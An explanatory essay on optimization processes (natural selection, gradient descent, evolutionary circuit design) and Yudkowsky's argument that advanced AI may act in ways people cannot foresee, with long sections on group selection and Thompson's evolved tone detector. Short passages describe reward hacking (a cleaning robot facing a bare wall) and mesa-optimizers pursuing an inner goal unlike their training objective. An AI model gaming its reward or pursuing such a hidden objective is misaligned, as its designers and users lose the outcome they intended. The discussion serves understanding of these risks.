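# Optimization processes that act intelligently but not like humans, and what they suggest about predicting advanced AI

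## Optimization processes and the claim about advanced AI

An optimization process is any process that pushes outcomes toward a high score on some measure, with or without a mind. Natural selection is one, since over many generations it fills a population with organisms that are good at leaving descendants. The programs that engineers use to search for circuit designs and the training that produces a modern AI system are also optimization processes. Such processes have produced many clever-looking solutions that few people would have thought of. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, infer from this record that the first general AI systems, which could do most kinds of intellectual work people do, may be equally hard for people to reason about.

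Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made this case in a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, and in essays from 2007 and 2008.

### Propose, score, keep

Most optimization processes repeatedly generate candidates, score them, and keep those that score well for the next round. The measure used to score candidates is called the objective, or fitness in biology and reward in reinforcement learning. The set of all candidates a process could produce is its search space.

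Suppose that only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings of ten light switches is right, and that a meter shows how many switches are in the correct position. A program can find the right setting by starting from a random one, flipping each switch once, and undoing each flip that lowers the meter reading before moving to the next switch. It does this without a model of the wiring or any prior knowledge of the right setting.

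An evolutionary algorithm does this on a larger scale. It copies candidates with random changes and keeps those that score best, usually with a whole population in memory at once. The engineer supplies a way to write a candidate as a string of numbers and a way to score it, and the program does the rest.

In natural selection, mutation and the reshuffling of genes produce the candidates, and a gene's score is the number of copies of it that reach the next generation. Nobody supplies the candidates or the scores, and scoring and keeping are a single event. As Yudkowsky writes in *An Alien God* (2007), mutation is random but selection is not, and the effect of a small correlation between a gene and reproduction adds up over millions of years. Some cases in biology do not fit this description. One gene variant can displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. A population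 going through this cycle is not progressing toward anything, so it makes no sense to call it an optimizer while it does so.

Gradient descent is training that changes a network's numbers in small steps, each in the direction that lowers its error. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, its weights. For each weight *w* the training program works out how steeply the error *E* rises or falls as *w* changes, and then moves *w* a little way downhill:

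new *w* = old *w* − η × (d*E*/d*w*)

Here η is a small step size. If the error is (*w* − 3)², the weight starts at 0 and η is 0.1, then the slope is −6. The first step moves the weight to 0.6 and reduces the error from 9 to 5.76, and further steps bring the weight close to 3. Unlike random mutation, this method uses the slope to choose a direction that reduces the error, so proposing a change and scoring it are partly combined. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible weights and improve them against an objective.

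Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, making actions that earned reward more likely. For example, a program learning to steer a character through a maze starts with more or less random moves. When a run happens to end at the exit, the program receives a reward, and training adjusts its weights to make the moves in that run more likely. The designers define the reward but don't specify which route the program should take.

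Designers nearly always write a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what they want, and a system can meet the objective without doing what they intended. If a cleaning robot earns reward whenever its camera registers no dirt, it can earn full reward by facing a bare wall. Researchers use the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for scoring well on an objective in a way its designers did not intend.

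### Optimization in bits

How much has an optimization process achieved? Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed a way to put a number on it. Rank all possible outcomes by the objective. Count those at least as good as the outcome that actually occurred, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. Then take the logarithm to base 2 and reverse its sign:

optimization in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

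With the ten switches, only 1 of the 1,024 settings is as good as the perfect one, so a program that finds it has exerted 10 bits of optimization. A program that gets nine switches right has exerted about 6.5 bits, because 11 settings are at least that good (the perfect one and the ten with a single mistake). Getting five right, which is roughly what chance would produce, is worth 0.7 bits. Each additional bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached, so 20 bits correspond to about one outcome in a million. When outcomes vary continuously, volumes replace counts.

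Yudkowsky uses the example of a Toyota Corolla. Of all the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms, only a vanishingly small fraction would make a vehicle, let alone one as good as a Corolla. The car is therefore highly optimized, but it is not optimal, because other arrangements would be faster and safer and use less fuel.

*Measuring Optimization Power*, from October 2008, gives the number a second interpretation. It measures how surprised an observer should be by the outcome if no optimization process was at work, so a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence that one was. A reader commented under the essay that this inference needs care. If every process of the relevant kind would reach at least 100 bits, an outcome of only 10 bits is evidence against such a process, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts. An observer has to compare how probable the outcome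 is with such a process and without one.

The observer also has to know the ranking. Thirty coin flips always produce some string, and any particular string has a chance of about one in a billion, so one could credit a hidden mind with 30 bits for having wanted exactly that string. Yudkowsky answers that an observer should suppose a goal only where doing so improves predictions or shortens the description of events. If a coin always lands heads, supposing that it has a goal adds nothing to the description "it always lands heads." But an opponent of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, can predict that it will win much more easily than which moves it will make, whereas nobody can normally predict where billiard balls will come to rest without following each collision. Much of the later claim about AI depends on the idea that an observer may be confident about a result without knowing the steps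 that lead to it.

The measure doesn't capture how difficult a search is. If the meter in the switch example is replaced with a lamp that lights only when all ten positions are right, the search has nothing to guide it. It may have to try all 1,024 settings, where ten tries were enough with the meter, but the result is still worth 10 bits. Two readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised versions of this objection. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly toward it. Tim Tyler objected that a measure that ignores the number of trials will usually rank exhaustive search as the best algorithm.

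Yudkowsky uses bits to measure what a process achieved, and defines intelligence as that achievement relative to the time, material and computation spent on it. By this standard he calls evolution stupid, even though it produced butterflies, which engineers cannot yet build. He also concedes that nobody can calculate the bits exactly outside small, formal problems. Any figure in bits also depends on the choice of baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such proposals, makes the baseline explicit by starting from a default distribution, which describes what one would expect to happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action.

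### Seeming intelligence and surprise

A solution is seemingly intelligent if it is effective, meaning it scores well on the objective, and original, meaning the people watching would not have proposed it. This doesn't imply that a mind produced it. A program as simple as the switch-flipper could produce such a solution if the circuit were complicated enough and the observers had guessed wrong.

Unlike effectiveness, which depends on the objective, originality depends on the observer. People are surprised when an outcome doesn't match their expectations, so a chess move that surprises a beginner may bore a grandmaster. Treating surprise as a property of the move would be an example of what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy, which is confusing a state of knowledge with a property of an object. Yudkowsky similarly observes that humans give no credit for solutions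 they find obvious, however hard a chimpanzee or a snail would find them. And if a short program solves a thousand problems, they tend to count one clever act of programming rather than a thousand solutions.

A catalogue of surprising solutions is therefore partly a catalogue of human expectations, and it helps to know where those come from.

### Using oneself as a model

People predict one another largely by simulation. To guess how a colleague will take bad news, they imagine receiving it themselves. In the draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) calls this querying your own brain and offers an evolutionary explanation of why it works.

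Suppose a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one, independently of the others. Then only one organism in 1,024 has the complete set. A gene that is useful only alongside the other nine gives almost no advantage, so selection cannot favour it until the others are common. Complex, interdependent machinery must therefore be close to universal in a sexually reproducing species. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. The same should hold for the machinery of the mind, and Yudkowsky cites anthropological and psychological work reporting that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise and show them with the same facial expressions. Because human brains are built alike, a person can use their own as a reasonably good model of someone else's.

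*Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, adds a guess that primates first learned to model other apes, to tell friend from foe, and then found it useful to model themselves. The supplement treats the wince people feel when someone else drops a rock on a toe as a lucky product of this architecture, one that minds in general need not have.

Anthropomorphism is the same habit applied to systems that lack the shared machinery. It means predicting them as if they had human motives, limits and common sense. People seem to do this even when it contradicts their stated beliefs. Yudkowsky reports a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, whose subjects firmly professed that God can be in many places and attend to many things at once. When the same subjects retold or answered questions about stories in which God rescues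 people, they described a being who was in one place and did one task at a time. Barrett and Keil gave another group matching stories about a superintelligent computer called Uncomp, with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. These subjects humanized the computer too, though significantly less than the others had humanized God. Imagining and retelling stories is quite different from forecasting what a real machine will do, but the experiment suggests that knowing a system is unlike a human is not enough to stop a person from picturing it as one.

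### The space of possible minds

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) begins from the philosopher Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Yampolskiy equates minds with software and argues that there are infinitely many of them.

Yudkowsky pictures the space of possible minds as a map. All humans occupy a tiny circle, inside a slightly larger one for biological life, and the rest of the map is minds in general. The whole map sits within a still larger space of optimization processes. Natural selection is in that larger space but outside the map, because it builds complex machinery without a mind. Two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia, so "AI" does not name a kind of thing in the way "human" does.

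In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky considers only minds whose design fits into a trillion bits. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion such designs, so a claim that all minds do something has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one does it has as many chances to be true. He concludes that one should avoid saying either that all minds will do a thing or that none will, and he calls the question of what AIs will be like a trick question. His argument is meant to show that knowing a particular system is intelligent isn't enough to predict what it will do, and that a prediction has to start from how the system works.

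### The argument

Yudkowsky set out these ideas in separate pieces between 2006 and 2008. The draft of the chapter, dated August 2006, contained the account of anthropomorphism and the map. *An Alien God*, in November 2007, presented natural selection as a designer with no mind to reason with. *Thou Art Godshatter*, later that month, discussed how what humans want differs from what selection favours. The essays on minds in general and on optimization followed between June and October 2008. Oxford University Press published the chapter that same year in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković.

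The chapter also explains why engineers can normally predict what they build. A theorem that the logician Henry Rice proved in 1953 implies that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it performs multiplication. Yet engineers make chips that multiply reliably, because they restrict themselves to designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer needs to know that a particular bridge will carry at least 30 tons, not what an arbitrary heap of steel would carry. Yudkowsky worried that researchers might arrive at AI by accumulating algorithms that happen to work, much as evolution accumulated mutations, and so never understand what they built in this way.

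Put together, the material gives an argument of roughly this form:

1. Optimization processes can find highly effective solutions without having minds, and without following any procedure that resembles human thought.
2. People predict other agents mainly by using themselves as a model. This works between humans because humans share nearly all of their complex mental machinery.
3. Applied to an optimization process that does not share the machinery, the method produces confident and often mistaken predictions, and people tend to use it even when they know better.
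4. The space of possible AI designs is vastly larger than the space of human minds, and being generally capable does not by itself place a system near the human part of it.
5. Developers may obtain general AI systems by searching for what scores well, without understanding in detail how the resulting systems work.

The first general AI systems may act effectively in ways that people do not foresee, even people who correctly expect the systems to be effective.

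"Ways that people do not foresee" covers several things that are easy to confuse. A system's methods may be unlike ours while its goal is familiar. When a chess program plays a baffling move, its goal is still checkmate. Yudkowsky also imagines the reverse, in which explorers find alien machinery in space and notice that its cables are flexible, high-temperature superconductors. They could recognize a superb solution to the problem of carrying electricity without knowing what the electricity was for.

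Goals are a separate question. Pulp magazine covers used to show insect-like monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a creature with a completely different evolutionary history would share the illustrator's taste. Yudkowsky notes that a defender of the picture can always move the explanation back a step, for instance by suggesting that advanced aliens would re-engineer themselves to like soft skin. But an alien that likes exoskeletons has no reason to want that change, so the defense still assumes a human preference, just at an earlier step.

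Finally, a system may fail in ways unlike ours. Certain human abilities usually go together, so someone who can prove theorems can generally count. An observer who expects the same of a machine may trust it with an easy task because it did a hard one. Evidence about any one of the three is little help in predicting the other two, so a strange move in a board game is not evidence that the system has an unusual goal.

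### The outer process and the inner optimizer

It is also ambiguous which process is doing the optimizing. Training searches for a network, and the finished network may or may not carry out a search of its own.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its human designer did the searching. Most networks that classify images also do no such search. This definition is narrower than Yudkowsky's test, which a system passes if an observer can predict it better by thinking about its goals. An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system is an optimizer in the narrower sense.

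A network could, however, run a planning algorithm, predicting the results of several plans, comparing them, and acting on the best. It would then be an inner optimizer, a system that searches for ways to reach its own goals and was itself produced by an optimization process. Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below", and call the training process that produced it the base optimizer. They stress that the term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

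The distinction matters for prediction because the two objectives can differ. Programmers write the training objective, but the inner objective is whatever happened to produce good scores during training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors or to the red objects with equal competence, and the programmers could not have predicted which from the training scores.

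Hubinger and colleagues also use evolution as an illustration. To a first approximation, selection favours organisms by inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies of an organism's genes that it passes on both directly and through its relatives. Plants respond with fixed routines that selection has already filtered. Humans also plan, and for things other than fitness. No human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, as Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter*, and people who did not want children invented condoms. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, as proof that a search process can produce a searcher with different aims.

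## Natural selection and the biologists who expected restraint

Natural selection has no mind whose viewpoint an observer could take, yet well into the 1960s some professional biologists expected it to produce roughly what a careful gamekeeper would want. The best known, the zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards, argued in *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962) that animals limit their own breeding to keep their numbers below the level at which they would run out of food. He thought that flocking and contests over territory let them gauge how crowded their habitat had become. Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton also believed that predators would hold back to spare their prey, as Yudkowsky recounts in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007). Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, argued more loosely that behaviour was "for the good of the species", but did so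 without studying survival value in the field, according to the encyclopedia article *Group selection*.

These biologists were trying to explain why many animals have fewer offspring than they evidently could. In 1887 C. L. Phillips kept taking eggs from the nest of a red-shafted flicker, a woodpecker that normally lays eight to ten, and the bird laid 71 in a little over ten weeks. If a population that breeds without limit eats all its food and starves, groups whose members hold back should outlast others, and restraint might have evolved because it helps the group. Biologists call this kind of process group selection.

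### Restraint inside a single group

Suppose that 99% of the foxes in a valley carry a gene for restrained breeding, and the other 1% breed without restraint and leave 25% more offspring. The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the number of unrestrained foxes divided by the number of restrained ones. The odds start at 1 to 99, and each generation multiplies them by 1.25:

odds after *t* generations = (1/99) × 1.25ᵗ

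After 20 generations the odds are about 0.88, and dividing 0.88 by 1.88 gives a share of 47%.

| Generation | Share of unrestrained foxes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 47% |
| 30 | 89% |
| 40 | 99% |

The number of rabbits doesn't appear in the formula. If the foxes overhunt and famine kills half of all cubs, both kinds of fox lose half their cubs, so an unrestrained fox still raises 1.25 times as many as a restrained one. Rabbits that restrained foxes leave uneaten feed their unrestrained neighbours' cubs just as much as their own. Restraint also has trouble spreading when it is rare, because the ratio of restrained to unrestrained foxes falls by a fifth every generation.

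In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), the American biologist George Williams made the general case against explaining traits by their benefit to the group. He argued that group selection, though possible, would usually be weak because groups form and die out far more slowly than individuals do, and that biologists should not invoke it when selection among individuals would explain the same facts. A herd of deer may escape wolves because it is fast, but it became fast because faster deer outran slower ones. A gene for rattles has to spread by leaving more copies of itself in rattlesnakes, but Williams remarked that many non-biologists think rattlesnakes have rattles for the benefit of people who might otherwise step on them.

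The flicker's small clutch has an explanation of this kind. A parent has limited food, so a bird that lays eight small eggs may raise fewer surviving chicks than one that lays four big ones. Selection among individuals favours whatever clutch size gives the most survivors. The bird isn't giving anything up for its neighbours, although its small clutch looks like restraint. It will still overuse a shared food supply if that lets it raise more of its own chicks.

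Yudkowsky says observation did more than mathematics to settle the argument, because predators turned out not to restrain their breeding, and predator and prey populations crash all the time. He cites no study for this and admits he has forgotten which species was in dispute.

### When selection between groups can win

The result can change when there are many groups and they differ from one another. In 1970 George Price published an equation that divides the total change into a part that comes from differences between groups and a part that comes from what happens inside them. Let *Z* be the share of restrained breeders in a group, and *W* the average number of offspring per member of that group. For groups of equal size,

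*w̄* × Δ*Z̄* = Cov(*W*, *Z*) + E(*W* × Δ*Z*)

Here *w̄* is the average number of offspring in the whole population, and Δ*Z̄* is the change in the overall share of restrained breeders over one generation. The covariance Cov(*W*, *Z*) is positive if groups with more restrained breeders leave more offspring. E(*W* × Δ*Z*) is the average change in that share within groups, weighted by each group's output. It is negative in the fox example because the unrestrained foxes increase their share in every group that has both kinds. Restraint spreads overall if the covariance outweighs this loss.

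Suppose two valleys have 100 foxes each. In the first, 80 foxes are restrained and game is plentiful, so each restrained fox leaves 2 offspring and each unrestrained fox leaves 2.5. In the second, only 20 are restrained and game is scarce, so restrained foxes leave 1 each and unrestrained foxes leave 1.25. The first valley produces 210 young foxes, of which 160 are restrained, and the second produces 120, of which 20 are restrained. The restrained share falls from 80% to 76% in the first valley and from 20% to 17% in the second, but it rises from 50% to 54.5% overall because the first valley produces so many more foxes. In the equation, the covariance is 0.135 and the loss inside the groups is 0.06. Dividing the difference, 0.075, by the average of 1.65 offspring gives the overall gain of 4.5 percentage points.

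This gain lasts only if groups break up and form again often enough, and in a way that keeps restrained breeders together. If the young foxes all mix and then settle at random in large groups, every new group has about the same share of restrained breeders. The covariance is close to zero, and the share falls to 49% after one more generation. If the valleys never mix, the unrestrained foxes eventually take over each of them, as in the table.

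*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* gives the condition for restraint to evolve as *C*/*B* < *F*ST, where *C* is the cost to the animal that holds back, *B* is the benefit to its neighbours, and *F*ST is the average relatedness between the animal and a randomly chosen neighbour who benefits. If neighbours are no more related than strangers, *F*ST is zero and no benefit is large enough. If *F*ST is 0.05, the benefit must be more than twenty times the cost. Full siblings share half their genes, so the benefit need only be more than twice the cost. An animal may therefore evolve to give up one unit of food so that its brother gets three.

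Yudkowsky also cites a simulation in which restraint barely survives. Altruism lowers an individual's fitness by 3%, groups made up entirely of altruists are twice as fit as entirely selfish ones, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of all deaths. Under these conditions, altruists and selfish individuals coexist. Doubling the group size to 50 eliminates the altruists, and so does doubling the fitness loss to 6%. If the loss is above 10%, altruists survive only when groups are as small as about five members. The restrained foxes in the table lose more than that, leaving a fifth fewer offspring than their neighbours.

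*F*ST depends on how a population is structured, so the condition holds in some species but not others. Animals can also evolve ways to punish or suppress cheats, which makes cheating less advantageous and, as Yudkowsky concedes, changes the calculation entirely.

### Wade's flour beetles

*Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976) reports an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade created conditions that are rare in nature. He kept many separate populations of the red flour beetle, *Tribolium castaneum*, and selected among whole populations every 37 days. In one treatment, the populations with the most adults founded the next set, and in another, those with the fewest did. He also kept a series of populations that he did not select for size, which showed what selection among individuals would do without his intervention.

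In those control populations, the average fell from over 200 adults to about 50. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds of selection, populations chosen for large size averaged 178 adults and those chosen for small size averaged 20. Choosing among populations therefore had a large effect in both directions. But 178 is below where the controls began, so selection for large size had mainly held off a decline. The controls are also poor evidence for harmony in nature, because selection among individuals had caused their numbers to fall.

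Later experiments also supported the idea that selection between groups can work. According to *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a history from Prosocial World that defends the theory, Wade's student Charles Goodnight reviewed the literature and found that every laboratory experiment on group selection had shown an effect. *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000), a review that also covered natural populations, reports that selection between groups was often as strong as selection between individuals.

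The same review describes experiments in which selecting individual plants for large leaves produced plants with smaller leaves, and selecting individual beetles for a tendency to emigrate produced lines that emigrated less. The traits depended on interactions among neighbours. For example, a plant may have large leaves partly because it shades the plants around it. When its offspring fill a pot, they shade one another, and none of them grows well. An experimenter who thinks of leaf size as a property of one plant will wrongly predict larger leaves.

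Eldakar and Gallup (2011), in *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, compared the output of groups of water striders, insects whose males can harm females by harassing them. Over three weeks, pools with highly aggressive males barely grew, while pools with less aggressive males produced three times as many adults. Aggressive males have the advantage within a pool, so the two parts of Price's equation, selection within groups and selection between them, favor opposite traits here.

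None of this proves that group selection is common in the wild, since experimenters can choose whole populations and prevent migration between them. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* says group selection works better when groups are small and made up of close relatives, migration is low, and whole groups die out. It adds that most biologists think this combination is too rare to explain much cooperation, although the debate continues. *Caenorhabditis* nematodes may come close to meeting these conditions. Small numbers settle on short-lived patches of habitat, multiply there, and send out dispersers when the patch gets crowded. *Parental-effect gene-drive elements under partial selfing* considers selection among groups likely to be quite important for these worms. Even reproductive restraint can evolve, as Goldsby and colleagues found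 in some of their competing groups of self-replicating computer programs.

Defenders of multilevel selection, as biologists now call it, are therefore right that selection acts between groups as well as within them, and that ignoring selection between groups can give wrong answers. Often the disagreement is about how to describe what happened, because the same change can be counted as selection among groups or as selection among individuals who help their relatives. Dimond argues in a dissertation on the controversy that it was several related debates. Wade's results are strong evidence in the debate over whether group selection can work, but much weaker evidence in the debate over whether wild predators spare their prey.

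### Did the beetles eat their young?

Yudkowsky uses Wade's experiment, which selected beetles for small populations, to make a different point. He writes that the adults "adapted to cannibalize eggs and larvae, especially female larvae," rather than restraining their breeding as group selectionists had expected. He calls this outcome massively obvious in retrospect.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith checked the story against Wade's 1976 paper, which Yudkowsky cites, and could not find the result there. In a footnote to *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024), he says that, as he reads the paper's table, adults in the small-population lines ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the controls, and at about the same rates as the large-population lines. He found nothing about female larvae in particular, and wondered whether Yudkowsky had another paper in mind. Yudkowsky may have, since Wade also published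 *An Experimental Study of Group Selection* in 1977.

Goldsby and colleagues, on the other hand, write that selection for small populations led to higher rates of cannibalism. Part of the conflict comes from averaging. The table in Wade's 1976 paper gives one average for all the small-population lines, but in the text he also examines each population separately. They differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits he measured. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others took longer to develop or laid fewer eggs. His explanation is that a population can stay small in many ways, and different populations had arrived at different ones.

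Yudkowsky's version is therefore partly right about the eggs and larvae, but it presents one of several responses as the only one, and the 1976 paper does not support the detail about females. It also leaves out the result that fits his argument least well, which is that some populations kept their numbers down by laying fewer eggs. This is close to what the group selectionists expected, although nothing in the experiment suggests that these beetles were holding back for anyone's benefit.

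Cannibalism was still a sensible guess, because red flour beetles eat their own species' eggs in ordinary conditions. *Effects of flour conditioning on cannibalism of T. castaneum eggs and pupae* reports that larvae ate 12 eggs over four days, adult females ate seven, and males ate the fewest. *Physiological Bases of Genetic Differences in Cannibalism Behavior* (Giray, Luyten and colleagues, 2001) reports that laboratory strains of a related species kept their different rates of cannibalism for over two decades without selection to maintain them. Cannibalism also strongly affects how many of these beetles survive, so Wade's selection had heritable variation to act on.

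One reader of Yudkowsky's essay, in a reply titled *Are we really still beating up on group selectionism here, Eliezer?*, argued that the cannibalism story would support group selection if it were true, because Wade had selected for small populations and got them, by whatever means. That is correct, since Wade selected only on the number of adults and not on how the beetles reached it. But the early group selectionists had also predicted the method, which was restraint.

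Yudkowsky thinks the biologists went wrong by starting with an attractive picture of nature in balance and then looking for a mechanism that would produce it. Had they started from the mechanism, he thinks, they would have considered eating other animals' young long before they considered voluntary restraint. He offers little direct evidence for this account of their thinking, and the flicker's clutch shows that they also had facts to explain. The beetles do support a weaker version of his point, that someone who knows exactly what a process selects for may still be unable to say which of many solutions it will find. That applies to people who expect cannibalism as well as those who expect restraint.

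### A powerful process without foresight

Yudkowsky published *An Alien God* in the same month as the essay on group selection, and it extends the argument from predators to nature in general. A fox looks well designed for catching rabbits, and a rabbit for escaping foxes. No engineer would build a toaster with one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it away. Nature contains such conflicts because each breeding population evolves separately, with fox genes competing against other fox genes and rabbit genes against other rabbit genes, rather than through a single designer.

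Each of them is slow by an engineer's standards. The 25% advantage in the fox example was very large. With a 1% advantage, a gene needs about 920 generations to spread from 1% of a population to 99%, or about 23,000 years for an animal with a 25-year generation. This does not include the wait for the right mutation to appear.

Evolution also can't go through a loss now to reach a gain later. In the human eye, the light-sensitive cells are at the back of the retina and the nerves come out at the front, so the nerves have to pass back through the retina to reach the brain, which leaves a blind spot. Some other animals evolved retinas that face the right way, so a better arrangement is possible. But getting there from the human eye would mean turning the cells around and rerouting the nerves at the same time. An animal in which a mutation had done only the first would be blind, and would probably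 leave no descendants in which the second could happen. A program that undoes every change that lowers its score can get stuck in the same way, on a solution that no single change improves.

Old elephants starve to death when their last set of teeth wears out. A quick or painless death would not reduce their number of descendants, because they have finished breeding, and a kind designer would surely give them one. But a gene for a painless death would leave no more copies of itself than a gene for a slow one, so natural selection cannot favour it. People who care about animals can think of many such kindnesses and argue persuasively that each would do no harm to reproduction. Yudkowsky's point is that natural selection has no mind that these arguments could persuade.

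Evolution can be predicted, even though these examples make it seem alien. A biologist who asks how a gene affects its own frequency would expect selection to neglect animals that have finished breeding. The same question led Williams to doubt that predators would evolve restraint. The failures Yudkowsky describes come from asking what a good designer would do. Students of evolution now learn to avoid that question, but they needed a theory of how evolution works to do so.

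### Is evolution an optimizer at all?

Some critics think that even the word "optimization" reintroduces the idea of a designer. On their view, animals are born and die, DNA takes part in chemical reactions, and an observer later notices which kinds remain. Nothing in this sequence compares options or aims at a result. Evolution would then be a name for a pattern in what survived, and calling it an optimizer would add a purpose that exists only in the observer's description.

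The critics ask what evolution is supposed to be optimizing. If it is the number of individuals, chickens, with over 30 billion alive, are doing better than 8 billion humans. Ants do better still, though their 20 quadrillion individuals belong to thousands of species. If it is the number of genes, one species of water flea has about 25% more than a human. If it is power over the environment, humans do well and mitochondria do badly, even though mitochondria, the descendants of free-living bacteria that became parts of larger cells, are present in most complex life. Each measure gives a different winner, and none is obviously what evolution optimizes rather than just what someone chose to measure.

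These measures all compare one species with another, but natural selection mostly acts on differences between variants within a population. The foxes in the valley can be measured definitely by how many offspring an unrestrained fox leaves for each one left by a restrained fox. That ratio was 1.25, which was enough to predict the mix of foxes in the valley 40 generations later. Natural selection therefore counts as an optimization process in the broad sense.

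Natural selection counts as an optimization process only with qualifications, and critics are right to insist on them. A gene's success depends on the environment and on the other variants present, so a gene that spreads in this century may decline in the next, and sometimes variants replace one another in a cycle. A gene can also spread without anything else improving. For instance, geneticists have proposed that natural selection maximizes the size at which a population settles, and Desharnais, Dennis and Costantino (1990) examined that hypothesis in *Genetic analysis of a population of Tribolium*, using the same species of beetle as Wade. In Wade's control populations, however, selection among individuals reduced population size.

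Supposing that gravity has the goal of making stars doesn't help explain why large clouds of hydrogen reliably collapse and ignite, just as supposing a goal doesn't help explain the coin that always lands heads. With living things, supposing a goal often helps a great deal. A zoologist who finds an unfamiliar organ can ask what it does for the animal's reproduction and get useful answers long before anyone has traced the chemistry that builds it. The word "optimizer" is useful in biology to that extent, as long as the writer also specifies which variants are competing and in which population. Wynne-Edwards's account of foxes and grouse required them to compete mainly as groups, which they mostly don't.

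## Circuits and physics experiments designed by search

An engineer who runs an evolutionary algorithm knows more about it than a biologist can know about natural selection, because the engineer writes the scoring function, can inspect every generation, and can take the finished product apart. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had all these advantages when he evolved an electronic circuit in the mid-1990s, but three years after publishing the result he could still explain only part of how the circuit worked.

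### Thompson's tone detector

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by writing to the chip's memory. He used a 10 × 10 corner of its 64 × 64 grid of cells. Each cell receives signals from its four neighbours, combines them by a simple logical rule such as AND or OR, and sends each neighbour either the result or one of the incoming signals. A string of 1,800 bits specifies the rules and connections of all 100 cells, so the search space has 2¹⁸⁰⁰ settings, a number with 542 digits.

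In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) wanted a circuit that could tell two tones apart. Its input was a square wave, a voltage that alternates between high and low, at 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles per second). The output had to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock, or time the wave with a capacitor and a resistor, but Thompson supplied neither. The circuit's cells react within a few nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while a cycle of the slow tone lasts a millisecond. The cells therefore had to distinguish durations roughly 100,000 times longer than their reaction time, which many people thought impossible.

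The search began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. The score was the difference between the two tones' averages. The computer copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents it picked by rank, with an average of 2.7 random changes per string. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

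Earlier attempts had failed using a score that registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and a logical 1. Like the lamp in the light-switch example, that score gave the search no sign of partial progress, whereas an average voltage rewards small improvements. Thompson also found that slight measurement errors gave points to useless circuits that just connected the input to the output. The search would get stuck on these, so he calibrated the score until they scored zero.

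| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| 0 | A constant 5 volts, whatever the input |
| 220 | Roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | Mostly high for the slow tone, still a copy of the fast one |
| 1,400 | Mostly high for the slow tone and mostly low for the fast one, with strange waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for the slow tone, high for the fast one, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct, apart from rare spikes |
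| 4,100 | Correct, with no visible spikes |

Between generations 1,400 and 2,800, the circuit switched which tone produced a high voltage. This didn't lower its score, which counted only the size of the voltage difference. Thompson thinks it is generally wise to leave a search as many ways to succeed as possible.

Thompson writes that the waveforms along the way would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. Designers treat a logic gate as having two states, but a gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies so strongly that its output is usually fully high or fully low. The two-state description holds only if designers follow certain rules. For example, a signal may loop back to affect its own source only at moments set by a clock or similar signal. Nothing in his score enforced these rules, and the final circuit was full of loops that broke them.

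### Cells that nothing connected to the output

Thompson then looked for cells the circuit didn't need. Only about half of the 100 had any path of wires leading to the output. A program set cells to a constant value, one after another, and released any cell if holding it constant made the score worse. By Thompson's count, the working circuit uses 32 cells. He also found that holding several cells constant made the circuit perform worse, even though no path connected them to the output.

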